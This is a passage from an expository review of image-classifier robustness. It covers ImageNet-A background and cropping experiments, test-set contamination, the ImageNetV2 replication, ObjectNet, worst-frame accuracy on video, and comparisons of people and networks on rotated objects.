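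The network also makes mistakes by applying a class too widely because of a simple shape. It labeled thin lines spreading from a point as "harvestman", the long-legged relative of spiders, and circles as "tricycle". Hendrycks and colleagues also followed a swimming alligator through several frames, and the label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

These are descriptions of selected examples, so they don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. They come with heat maps that mark the regions most important to the network's answer. Li and colleagues made heat maps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, of which ResNeXt-50 classified six correctly. For about 70% of the others, the highlighted region did not overlap the object at all. They judged the overlap by eye, and a heat map is only an indirect sign of what drove an answer, but the share is large enough to consider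 the background a possible cause of the errors.

### Finding the object first

Li and colleagues noticed that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small and that their surroundings are cluttered or unusual. For instance, most stingrays in ImageNet are under water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. If the surroundings mislead the classifier, its accuracy should rise when it is given only the object.

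They tested this with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then names what is in each. They trained it on all or a large share of the 110,664 ImageNet photographs that came with bounding boxes, and took the class of the most confident detection as the answer for the whole picture. They lacked the resources to train a full detector with their strongest classifier, EfficientNet-B7, so they had another network propose regions, gave the best 20 to EfficientNet-B7, and kept its most confident answer.

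They also removed the background by hand. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in every photograph, which gave 7,373 cropped pictures. They dropped the other 127 because these showed objects from several classes, or something the volunteers could not recognise even when they knew the label. A few were mislabelled, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it.

| Network | Whole photograph | Object located by a detector | Object cropped by hand |
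|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses crafted images as additional examples. The 53.95% in the last row was the best result at the time for a model trained only on ImageNet. The classifier reached 44.70% on its own, and locating the object added the other nine points.

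Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network receives every picture at a fixed size. In 41% of the cropped photographs, the object's longer side had spanned at most a quarter of the original frame, or 56 of 224 pixels. To separate the effect of enlargement from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave them to a ResNet-50 at about their original scale. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% after enlargement and zero for the whole photographs at the usual size. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to the missing background and the other eight to the larger object.

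This split is unreliable because ResNet-50 starts at zero. The photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so almost any change to them would let it get some right. A larger input size and a little extra training were enough to raise its accuracy to 3.91%. The EfficientNet-B7 results are safer evidence because that model had no part in the filtering. With AdvProp, cropping by hand cut its 55% error rate by 15 percentage points. Background and object size together explain a substantial part of its failures, but most of them remain after cropping.

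For the human test, Li and colleagues wanted photographs in which the background no longer mattered much. They left out very small objects, cropped each picture until the object filled about as much of it as in ImageNet, and discarded any cropped object that ResNet-50 now recognised. The remaining 3,286 photographs are called ImageNet-A-Plus, and the best network scored the 49.57% mentioned above on them. The second round of filtering again biased the set against ResNet-50, which scores zero on it.

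Two other experiments further limit how much the background can explain. Lau and colleagues replaced the background around an object with one of six new scenes, such as a beach, forest or road, and the detector's confidence in its label changed little. Its confidence also fell only modestly when they swapped patches inside the object's box, which obscured its shape. The detector still labeled a shark with its parts rearranged an "airplane". They conclude that their detector relies on local texture and small parts, and that it could have made more use of the background, since airplanes are rarely under water. However, detectors are trained on boxes drawn around objects, so they may depend on the surroundings less than classifiers do.

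Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a ResNet-18 together with a second network that covers unimportant parts of the picture with noise. The masks raised accuracy from 57.23% to 59.97% on ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, but only from 1.98% to 2.09% on ImageNet-A, or about eight photographs. The masks don't enlarge the object. A mask generator trained on ordinary photographs may well also keep the wrong part of an unusual one, whereas a person who draws the box by hand already knows what to look for.

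### Scores since 2021

Scores have risen a lot since then. Li and colleagues already mention 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained with a huge number of additional photographs from the web. EfficientNets are convolutional networks, so convolution itself did not prevent ResNet-50 and its contemporaries from scoring higher.

By 2025, models trained on large collections of captioned images had taken the lead. The paper *DINOv3* (2025) compares models by training a linear classifier on their features. On ImageNet-A, the caption-trained models SigLIP 2 and PE beat ViT-22B, the strongest model trained on labelled images. DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels, scores just below PE and above SigLIP 2.

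Smaller models are still far from solving ImageNet-A. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 50.10% accuracy for a medium-sized CLIP that had no training on ImageNet labels. Further training on ImageNet in the ordinary way raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy to 36.60%. The network's design did not change, and the extra training on ImageNet's typical photographs made it worse at classifying untypical ones.

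Jia and colleagues audited 22 vision-language models independently of their developers and found SigLIP 2 the strongest overall. Versions of CLIP further trained to resist crafted pixel changes scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same pattern in a ResNet-50, an older kind of model. The audit's heat maps also fit the background explanation. In cluttered ImageNet-A scenes, CLIP's heat maps spread over the picture, while SigLIP 2's stayed on the main object.

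The higher scores have not brought resistance to crafted attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A under such attacks was 0.00% both before and after the additional training.

The weaknesses that Hendrycks and colleagues found are real, but their networks had more in common than convolution. Nearly all had been trained on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same photographer's bias. Formby and colleagues' 2026 baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on those photographs, still scores about 2%. The shared weaknesses therefore seem to come from training modest networks on ImageNet, and the rise in scores since Hendrycks and colleagues' tests is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what convolutional networks can recognise.

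### Whether the test photographs were in the training data

The rise in accuracy would mean less if the newer models had been trained on ImageNet-A's images. Those images came from public websites, and web-scale training sets are also collected from the web. Li and colleagues raised this concern in 2021.

CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of test images, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. They tuned their detector to avoid false matches but could not check how many true copies it missed among 400 million examples. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's good results on natural photographs to such overlap. Its evidence comes from a small part of CLIP's training data and from Google Images searches, which found near-identical copies of pictures in another test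 set, ImageNetV2.

The most direct test is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images on which open versions of CLIP were trained. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with a duplicate in LAION-400M, recognising up to 69% of them, compared with 35% of those with no similar picture there.

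To remove this advantage, they measured how similar each test picture was to the closest ImageNet training photograph, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images was less accurate on some test sets, but its accuracy stayed high overall.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider ImageNet-A, but their argument relies mostly on ImageNet-Sketch and similar test sets. Their CLIP is also much smaller than the models that now lead on ImageNet-A. Some ImageNet-A photographs are very probably in some models' training data, which may account for a few points of the newest scores. But the increase from 2% to more than 80% is too large for copies to be a likely main cause.

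## Photographs and video gathered without consulting a classifier

ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so it cannot show how often networks fail on ordinary photographs. Other researchers chose pictures without looking at a classifier's predictions. They repeated the procedure that produced ImageNet's test pictures, asked people to photograph household objects in unusual positions, or took neighbouring frames from videos. People still decided which pictures to keep, and such decisions can change the scores a great deal.

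### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of work on the same 50,000 ImageNet test pictures had produced networks that suit only those pictures. They built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, matching the way the old one was made as closely as they could.

Recht and colleagues collected candidates for a new ImageNet test set from Flickr, the main source for the original, and used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 candidates and ticked those that showed a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The workers also did this for some of the original test pictures, and the researchers chose new ones with a similar spread of frequencies in each class.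 For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to fall in that range.

All the models did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The drop was not limited to convolutional networks. Fisher vectors, an earlier method, also lost 11 points.

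With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Overfitting to the old test set is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest networks most, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and tested this by choosing pictures from the same candidates in other ways.

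| How the new pictures were chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-ticked pictures in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs that most workers recognised, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about as much as it varies among the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The networks also did much better on the original pictures than on the matched set, even though the original pictures had a slightly lower average frequency (0.71 compared with 0.73).

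Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in the workers' ratings. Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers rate each picture, so a frequency of 0.75 was only an estimate. Because the candidates from Flickr included many poor pictures, one that scored 0.75 was more likely to have been lucky than an original picture with the same score. The paper compares this to flipping 10,000 fair coins ten times each. About ten of them will land heads every time, just as a coin rigged to always land heads would.

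The paper estimates the size of the effect with a simplified model, in which *n* workers rate each picture and the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β. In this model, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the matched set has the intended frequencies, and the rest has frequencies distributed as in the unfiltered pool. With the paper's illustrative values of ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the new set would resemble the unfiltered pool.

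Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each picture. On average, 85.2% of workers matched an original picture to its label, compared with 80.7% for a new one, so the new set was harder for people to match to its labels. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained.

This correction also matters for the claim that the networks fail in ways unlike people. Most of the lost accuracy came from pictures that people ticked less often, so people and networks agree to some extent about which photographs are difficult. The agreement is loose, because ticking pictures of a named class is easier than naming them unaided. Recht and colleagues also found some evidence against it. When they tested people on the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for the networks, the people did about as well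 on the new ones as on the old.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which every network ranks the pictures in the same order of difficulty. Each picture has a difficulty τ and each network a skill *s*, and the network is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

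Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers every network's accuracy and keeps their ranking the same, as in the experiment. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, and other models would fit the ranking equally well.

Networks have kept improving on the new set. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) reports that Model Soups ViT-G, a very large vision transformer, reaches 90.94% accuracy on the original pictures and 84.22% on the new ones. *LAION-C* (2025) argues more broadly that test sets designed to differ from ImageNet have become easier for models trained on huge web collections.

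### Household objects in unusual positions

The rebuilt test set still contains photographs that people chose to put on Flickr, so it keeps much of the photographers' bias. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms to use, whether to photograph the object from above, from the side or at 45 degrees, and which of 50 rotations to give it. The app showed a box with labelled faces turning into the required position, and the worker then lined the box up with the object on the screen. It did not show a picture of the object, to avoid steering workers towards typical examples.

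The workers took 95,824 photographs, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, in 313 classes. The checkers rejected only photographs that clearly broke the rules, to keep pictures that people find difficult. Classifiers still played a small part in the selection, because about 23% of the photographs showed a screen instead of a real object, and Barbu and colleagues say they removed these because models generally classify them very easily. Photographs of screens also break the instructions, so removing them is a much weaker form of selection than testing each picture on a network.

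Six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the 113 classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap didn't shrink.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the rotations, rooms and viewpoints, but their figures don't show how much each condition matters. For each class, they ranked the conditions from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged these rankings across classes. The best and worst conditions differed by about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for room and viewpoint. They write that the differences would be small if the conditions did not matter, but ranking noisy results creates differences by itself. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a network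 got 29% right in every room, the best and worst of the four would still differ by about 15 points on average by chance, though by less in classes that it almost always gets wrong. They also found that accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels when they kept only the best-performing conditions, but this too means choosing pictures by the network's own results.

ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in other ways, such as its use of phone cameras, indoor lighting and individual objects that people would not normally post pictures of online. Results on it reflect the combined effect of these differences. Isolating the effect of pose requires turning one object while keeping everything else fixed, which is easier with computer-rendered objects.

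Retraining a classifier on some ObjectNet pictures improves its accuracy there, but less than similar retraining does on other datasets. When Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 pictures per class, it reached 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points.

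### What a box around the object recovers

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that a network counts as wrong if it names another object in view, such as the table in a photograph of a banana on a kitchen table. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the boxes.

With his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole pictures. The gain over the published ObjectNet scores was only 10 to 15 points, because his networks did worse on whole pictures than those of Barbu and colleagues. He suspects that they averaged over altered copies of each test picture, which he did not do. The smaller figure is the safer one, though he expects that the boxes would help their code more than his results suggest. He estimates that even a 30-point gain would leave a gap of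 at least 15 points to ImageNet.

Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. As with the hand-cropped photographs from ImageNet-A, some of this gain may come from enlarging the object. Borji argues that ObjectNet scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's, while Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, often against uncluttered backgrounds. Borji acknowledges that he didn't measure the clutter, but the gain from the boxes supports his argument.

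While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed that some pictures had wrong labels. In others, a hand covered most of a sock, or the light was too dim to make out a printer. Some classes were hard to tell apart, such as a bath towel and a full-sized towel. In the longer version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he concludes that many of the pictures are hard even for people, and that those easy for networks also tend to be easy for people. These are his impressions from selected pictures. Barbu and colleagues estimate that people recognise about 95% of the objects, based on a pilot in which seven annotators said which objects were present in a scene. A person who lists everything in view is not penalised for naming the table as well as the banana, so the comparison with a network's single answer favours people.

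Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, used ObjectNet to compare 27 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each model, they measured how much its outputs differ between two ImageNet photographs of the same class, relative to two of different classes. Ranking the models by this measure gave almost the same order as ranking them by ObjectNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.984, where 1 means identical order). The correlation was still 0.949 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. A model's relative success on ObjectNet's unfamiliar scenes thus seems to follow from how consistently it treats ordinary photographs. These correlations don't measure how much of the original 40-to-45-point gap the models have closed.

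### Neighbouring frames of a video

Video captures small natural changes, such as a slight camera movement, a dog turning its head or a shift in the light within a third of a second. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took a random frame from each of several thousand videos, along with up to ten frames on either side. The videos came from two existing collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

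Fast motion can make even neighbouring frames look quite different, so four trained annotators compared each frame with the original. They marked a pair as dissimilar if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people easily overlook large changes in a sequence. They then discussed the doubtful pairs and kept a frame only if a strict majority judged it similar. They kept about 81% of the 71,660 pairs, which left 3,139 groups of similar frames.

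A network passes a group only if it gets every frame right:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ max *L*(*f*(*b*), *y*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of groups, *y*ᵢ is the correct label of group *i*, and *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum runs over all frames *b* in the group, so one wrong answer makes the whole group count as an error. Shankar and colleagues took the idea from the tests that keep the worst of several random rotations. Picking the worst of about 20 unaltered frames is still a small search.

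| Network | ImageNet-Vid frames, original | ImageNet-Vid frames, worst | YouTube-BB frames, original | YouTube-BB frames, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 also trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 also trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Network trained against crafted pixel changes | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |

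Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB across their 45 classifiers. The YouTube-BB median looks low, since most of the networks they list individually lose 13 to 17 points on that dataset. Most of the networks that lose less were trained further on video frames.

Without the human check, the drop for the ResNet-152 in the table would have been 1.8 points larger on ImageNet-Vid and 1.1 points larger on YouTube-BB, so unnoticed large changes between frames explain only a small part of it. Shankar and colleagues also suspected video compression artefacts, but networks trained on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures did no better. The annotators knew the label and only judged whether two frames looked alike, without having to name an object from a single frame. A few of the frames may therefore be hard for people too, though presumably no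 harder than their neighbours.

Networks lose far less accuracy on the average neighbouring frame than on the worst one. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took frames from the same YouTube collection and measured how often a network that was right on one frame was also right on a neighbouring one. According to Shankar and colleagues' summary, the best networks lost about 3 points within 0.3 seconds. They took their own YouTube frames from those that Gu and colleagues had used, so most of the difference between 3 points and 8 or more comes from scoring the worst frame instead of the average one. If each of 20 frames had an independent 3% chance of failure, nearly half of all groups would contain a failure. The ResNet-152 in the table fails in roughly 9% of the groups whose original frame it got right, so its errors are concentrated in a minority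 of scenes, as they are with one-pixel shifts.

Gu and colleagues found that more accurate networks were also more stable, both on video and when the cropping window moved. This seems to contradict Azulay and Weiss, who found modern networks less stable than older ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the black borders and small photographs in the earlier tests, whereas their own training and test pictures came from the same source. Across the 24 networks they trained, stability under crop shifts had a correlation of 0.97 with stability on video. The one-pixel tests therefore measure something that matters for real cameras, even though no camera moves in them.

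The failures on video differ from crafted attacks in how much individual pixels change. A common limit for such attacks allows each pixel to change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Gu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs that caused errors stayed within this limit. Most pairs exceed it by a wide margin, because a slight movement at the edge of a dark object can turn a black pixel white. The limit is a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike, but the result does mean that a network protected against changes of up to 16 has no guarantee on ordinary video. The network in the table that was trained against such changes lost somewhat less accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 but was still less accurate on the worst frames.

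### Small changes and unfamiliar scenes

ResNet-152 was evaluated on all of these tests and on ImageNet-A, and it was not used to choose any of the pictures. The table shows results for the version trained only on ImageNet.

| Test | Accuracy | Loss | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 67.0% | 11 points | New photographs of the usual kind |
| Worst similar frame, YouTube-BB | 46.5% | 14 points | A small change to one scene |
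| Worst similar frame, ImageNet-Vid | 57.0% | 16 points | A small change to one scene |
| ObjectNet | 29% | 40 to 45 points | Unfamiliar scenes and poses |
| ImageNet-A | 6% | about 84 points | Unfamiliar scenes, kept because ResNet-50 failed |

The accuracy losses have different baselines and cover different classes, so only large differences between them are informative. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A both contain untypical photographs, but the loss on ImageNet-A is about twice as large. The most obvious reason is that a related network was used to filter ImageNet-A's photographs. The students' choice of clear pictures would, if anything, have made ImageNet-A easier. ObjectNet's result is therefore a better guide to how such a network copes with unusual photographs of household objects, though it is partly due to clutter and a few wrong labels.

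With video, the network has usually recognised the object a fraction of a second before it fails, so the failure can't be due to an unfamiliar object or a missing class. ObjectNet has no earlier frame to serve as a control, and a network that misnames an upturned chair may never have seen a chair from below. In that case, the error reflects its training pictures at least as much as how it processes them. The rebuilt test set shows that the way people select pictures can cause a loss of about eight points, even without small changes to a picture or unfamiliar scenes.

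Further training on video frames helped ResNet-50 recognise objects in video far more than it made its answers consistent from one frame to the next. On ImageNet-Vid, this training raised accuracy by 13 points, but the accuracy lost on the worst frame barely changed, from 15.0 points to 15.1. On YouTube-BB, it raised accuracy by 34 points and reduced the loss on the worst frame from 13.2 points to 9.4.

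## People and networks tested on the same images

A network's mistake on a photograph is evidence about human vision only if people get the same photograph right under comparable conditions. In most of the experiments so far, the evidence on human performance is as weak as the estimated human score on ImageNet-A. A few experiments give people and networks the same test, and their results depend heavily on what the experimenters count as "the same".

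### What a failed test shows about an ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is a system's knowledge, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what the system does when tested. Native English speakers know the grammar but occasionally say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their attention or working memory fails. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

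Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to work out whether a failure reflects a missing ability or something else that hides the ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They expect things to fall, but their poor motor control hides it. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speaking English, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

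People and image classifiers also work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a network may receive every pixel equally sharply. An ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels, but a person can give any answer. Firestone proposes three ways to account for these differences: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits (a fixed list of labels, or a very brief look), or adapting the task to each of them. His examples of the first two come mainly from crafted attacks and fooling images.

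Firestone also gives the example that many convolutional networks label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", while people call it a cat. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose textures no longer matched their classes, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along, but their usual training photographs never required it. However, retraining changes a network's weights, so the experiment shows that convolutional networks can learn to use shape, and the original network may well have lacked that ability.

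He also describes a difference he thinks is real. Nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether two abstract shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes are the same, which people do easily. Some researchers took this as a sign that such tasks need feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, use a visual reasoning experiment to argue that feedback might not be necessary.

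Human performance needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Comparisons that use ImageNet-A are prone to this bias because students chose its photographs for being clear.

None of this affects the weakest version of the claim that networks are unlike humans, which is only that they give different answers. It matters most for the strongest version, that they use different processes, because a difference in answers may come from the test rather than from the processes.

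### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Researchers can isolate the effect of pose with computer-rendered objects, which they could not do with ObjectNet. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, recognised 83% of the renders in ordinary views. When they placed and turned the objects at random, its median accuracy was 3.09%.

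There is no matching figure for people. The random poses covered every angle and a wide range of distances. The network's correct answers were concentrated where the object was close to the camera, and some of the other renders must have been tiny. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but they did not run a controlled test of this, and they call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

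Their test of small changes is closer to the one-pixel experiments. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network classified correctly, then changed one angle or position at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, and the smallest sideways move was two pixels. These are the smallest changes that caused an error in 100 attempts, so they overstate how often an 8-degree turn causes one.

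Alcorn and colleagues also report that AlexNet failed on 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. This overlap adds almost no evidence of a shared weakness, because an ordinary AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong. They then trained an AlexNet on rendered poses of the 30 objects, and its error on them fell to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, which it had not been trained on, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time.

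In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects, each turned around one axis at a time. They kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. Accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average and was lowest at 90 degrees. Convolutional networks and vision transformers lost about the same amount of accuracy. The networks trained on the largest datasets generally did best. The most stable was EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million additional photographs, which lost 14.5 points.

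Turning and resizing an object together reduced accuracy more than either change alone. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the accuracy when both changed. For example, a network that gets 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized objects right would be expected to get 56% right when both change. EfficientNet-L2 got 75% right on objects changed in both ways.

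Real objects were easier for the networks than rendered ones. On frames from videos that people took while walking around household objects, the networks scored on average 5.2 points lower than on the same classes in the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and four of them scored almost the same on both. People who walk around a chair rarely film it from below, so rendered poses are probably harder than the views a network would get in ordinary use.

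Abbas and Deny compared the networks with people only by looking through the networks' failures. EfficientNet-L2 labelled a bicycle "unicycle" in many poses and a cannon "harp", mistakes they thought a person would not make. They conceded that a hammerhead shark with its head out of sight would fool people too.

### The same rotated objects shown to people

Abbas and Deny then helped run a proper test of people, reported in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The team chose 51 ImageNet classes, found a 3D model for each, and rendered every object in 180 random rotations without a background. They ran EfficientNet-L2 on all the images and kept, for each object, one upright view, one rotated view that the network got right, and one rotated view that it got wrong. EfficientNet-L2 made no mistakes on six of the objects,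 so the final set has 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly classified, and 45 rotated and misclassified.

For each picture, viewers chose between the correct label and the wrong answer EfficientNet-L2 had given or, if the network had been right, its next-best guess. The researchers skipped guesses that a non-specialist could not tell from the correct label, such as another kind of retriever. Random guessing scores 50%, and a viewer who recognises 40% of the objects and guesses the rest scores 70%.

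The 24 observers, mostly Finnish students, saw each picture briefly, 40 milliseconds for half of them and 150 for the other half. A flickering checkerboard followed for half a second, and then the two labels appeared. Nobody saw the same object in two poses, because seeing it once makes it easier to recognise from another angle. Each person then saw the same 49 pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds per picture on average.

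Ollikka and colleagues tested five vision-only networks, two convolutional networks and three vision transformers, and counted whichever of the two labels scored higher as the network's answer. They also tested seven vision-language models. Six of these received the picture with a written question and the two options, and SigLIP compared the picture directly with the two labels.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
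|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five on rotated objects | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
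| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with enough time lost no accuracy when the objects were rotated, while the vision-only networks lost more than 30 points. The artificial look of the pictures cannot explain the networks' drop, because the same networks got between 91% and 100% right on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees. So these networks are unlike people in at least the weakest sense, that they give different answers. The transformers also failed, so the difference isn't specific to convolution.

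The gap had almost closed for Gemini, a 2024 model since replaced by newer ones. Ollikka and colleagues offer several explanations. A vision-language model that receives both labels can check each against the picture, as a person can, whereas a vision-only network scores all 1,000 of its classes without being given the two options. Gemini may also have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on these objects, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about its training data to tell. Changing the wording of the question also made some difference, lowering Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 got wrong.

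### Whether the selection favoured people

Choosing pictures by a network's mistakes biases the test against networks, as it did with ImageNet-A. Ollikka and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised. People were still almost perfect on these, while the five networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG reached 82%. On the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong, the five averaged 54.2%, hardly better than guessing, while people did no worse than on the ones it had recognised. Other networks therefore shared EfficientNet-L2's mistakes much more than people did.

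The check also allows a fairer estimate of the overall score. EfficientNet-L2 failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures in the test, but Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the pictures it failed on made up 14.5% of the test, the five networks would average about 76% correct instead of 67%, and people would stay near 99%.

The comparison is still biased even on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 recognised, because the wrong label was the one this network scored highest after the right one. Other networks probably score that label highly too, but people may not find it plausible. Repeating the experiment with wrong labels taken from the mistakes people make at a glance would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of labels.

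### Whether the errors fall on the same pictures

People who saw rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%, nearly the same as SWAG. Brief exposure is one of the machine-like limits that Firestone recommends for people. Similar accuracy under this limit doesn't show that a network is a good model of a human glance, because two viewers can get the same score by failing on entirely different pictures. Testing the middle version of the unlike-human claim therefore requires error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and Meding introduced.

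Take two viewers who see the same *n* pictures. Let *e* be the number of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their accuracies. Then

*c*(observed) = *e* / *n*

*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

Two viewers who each get 70% of pictures right are expected to agree on 58% by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

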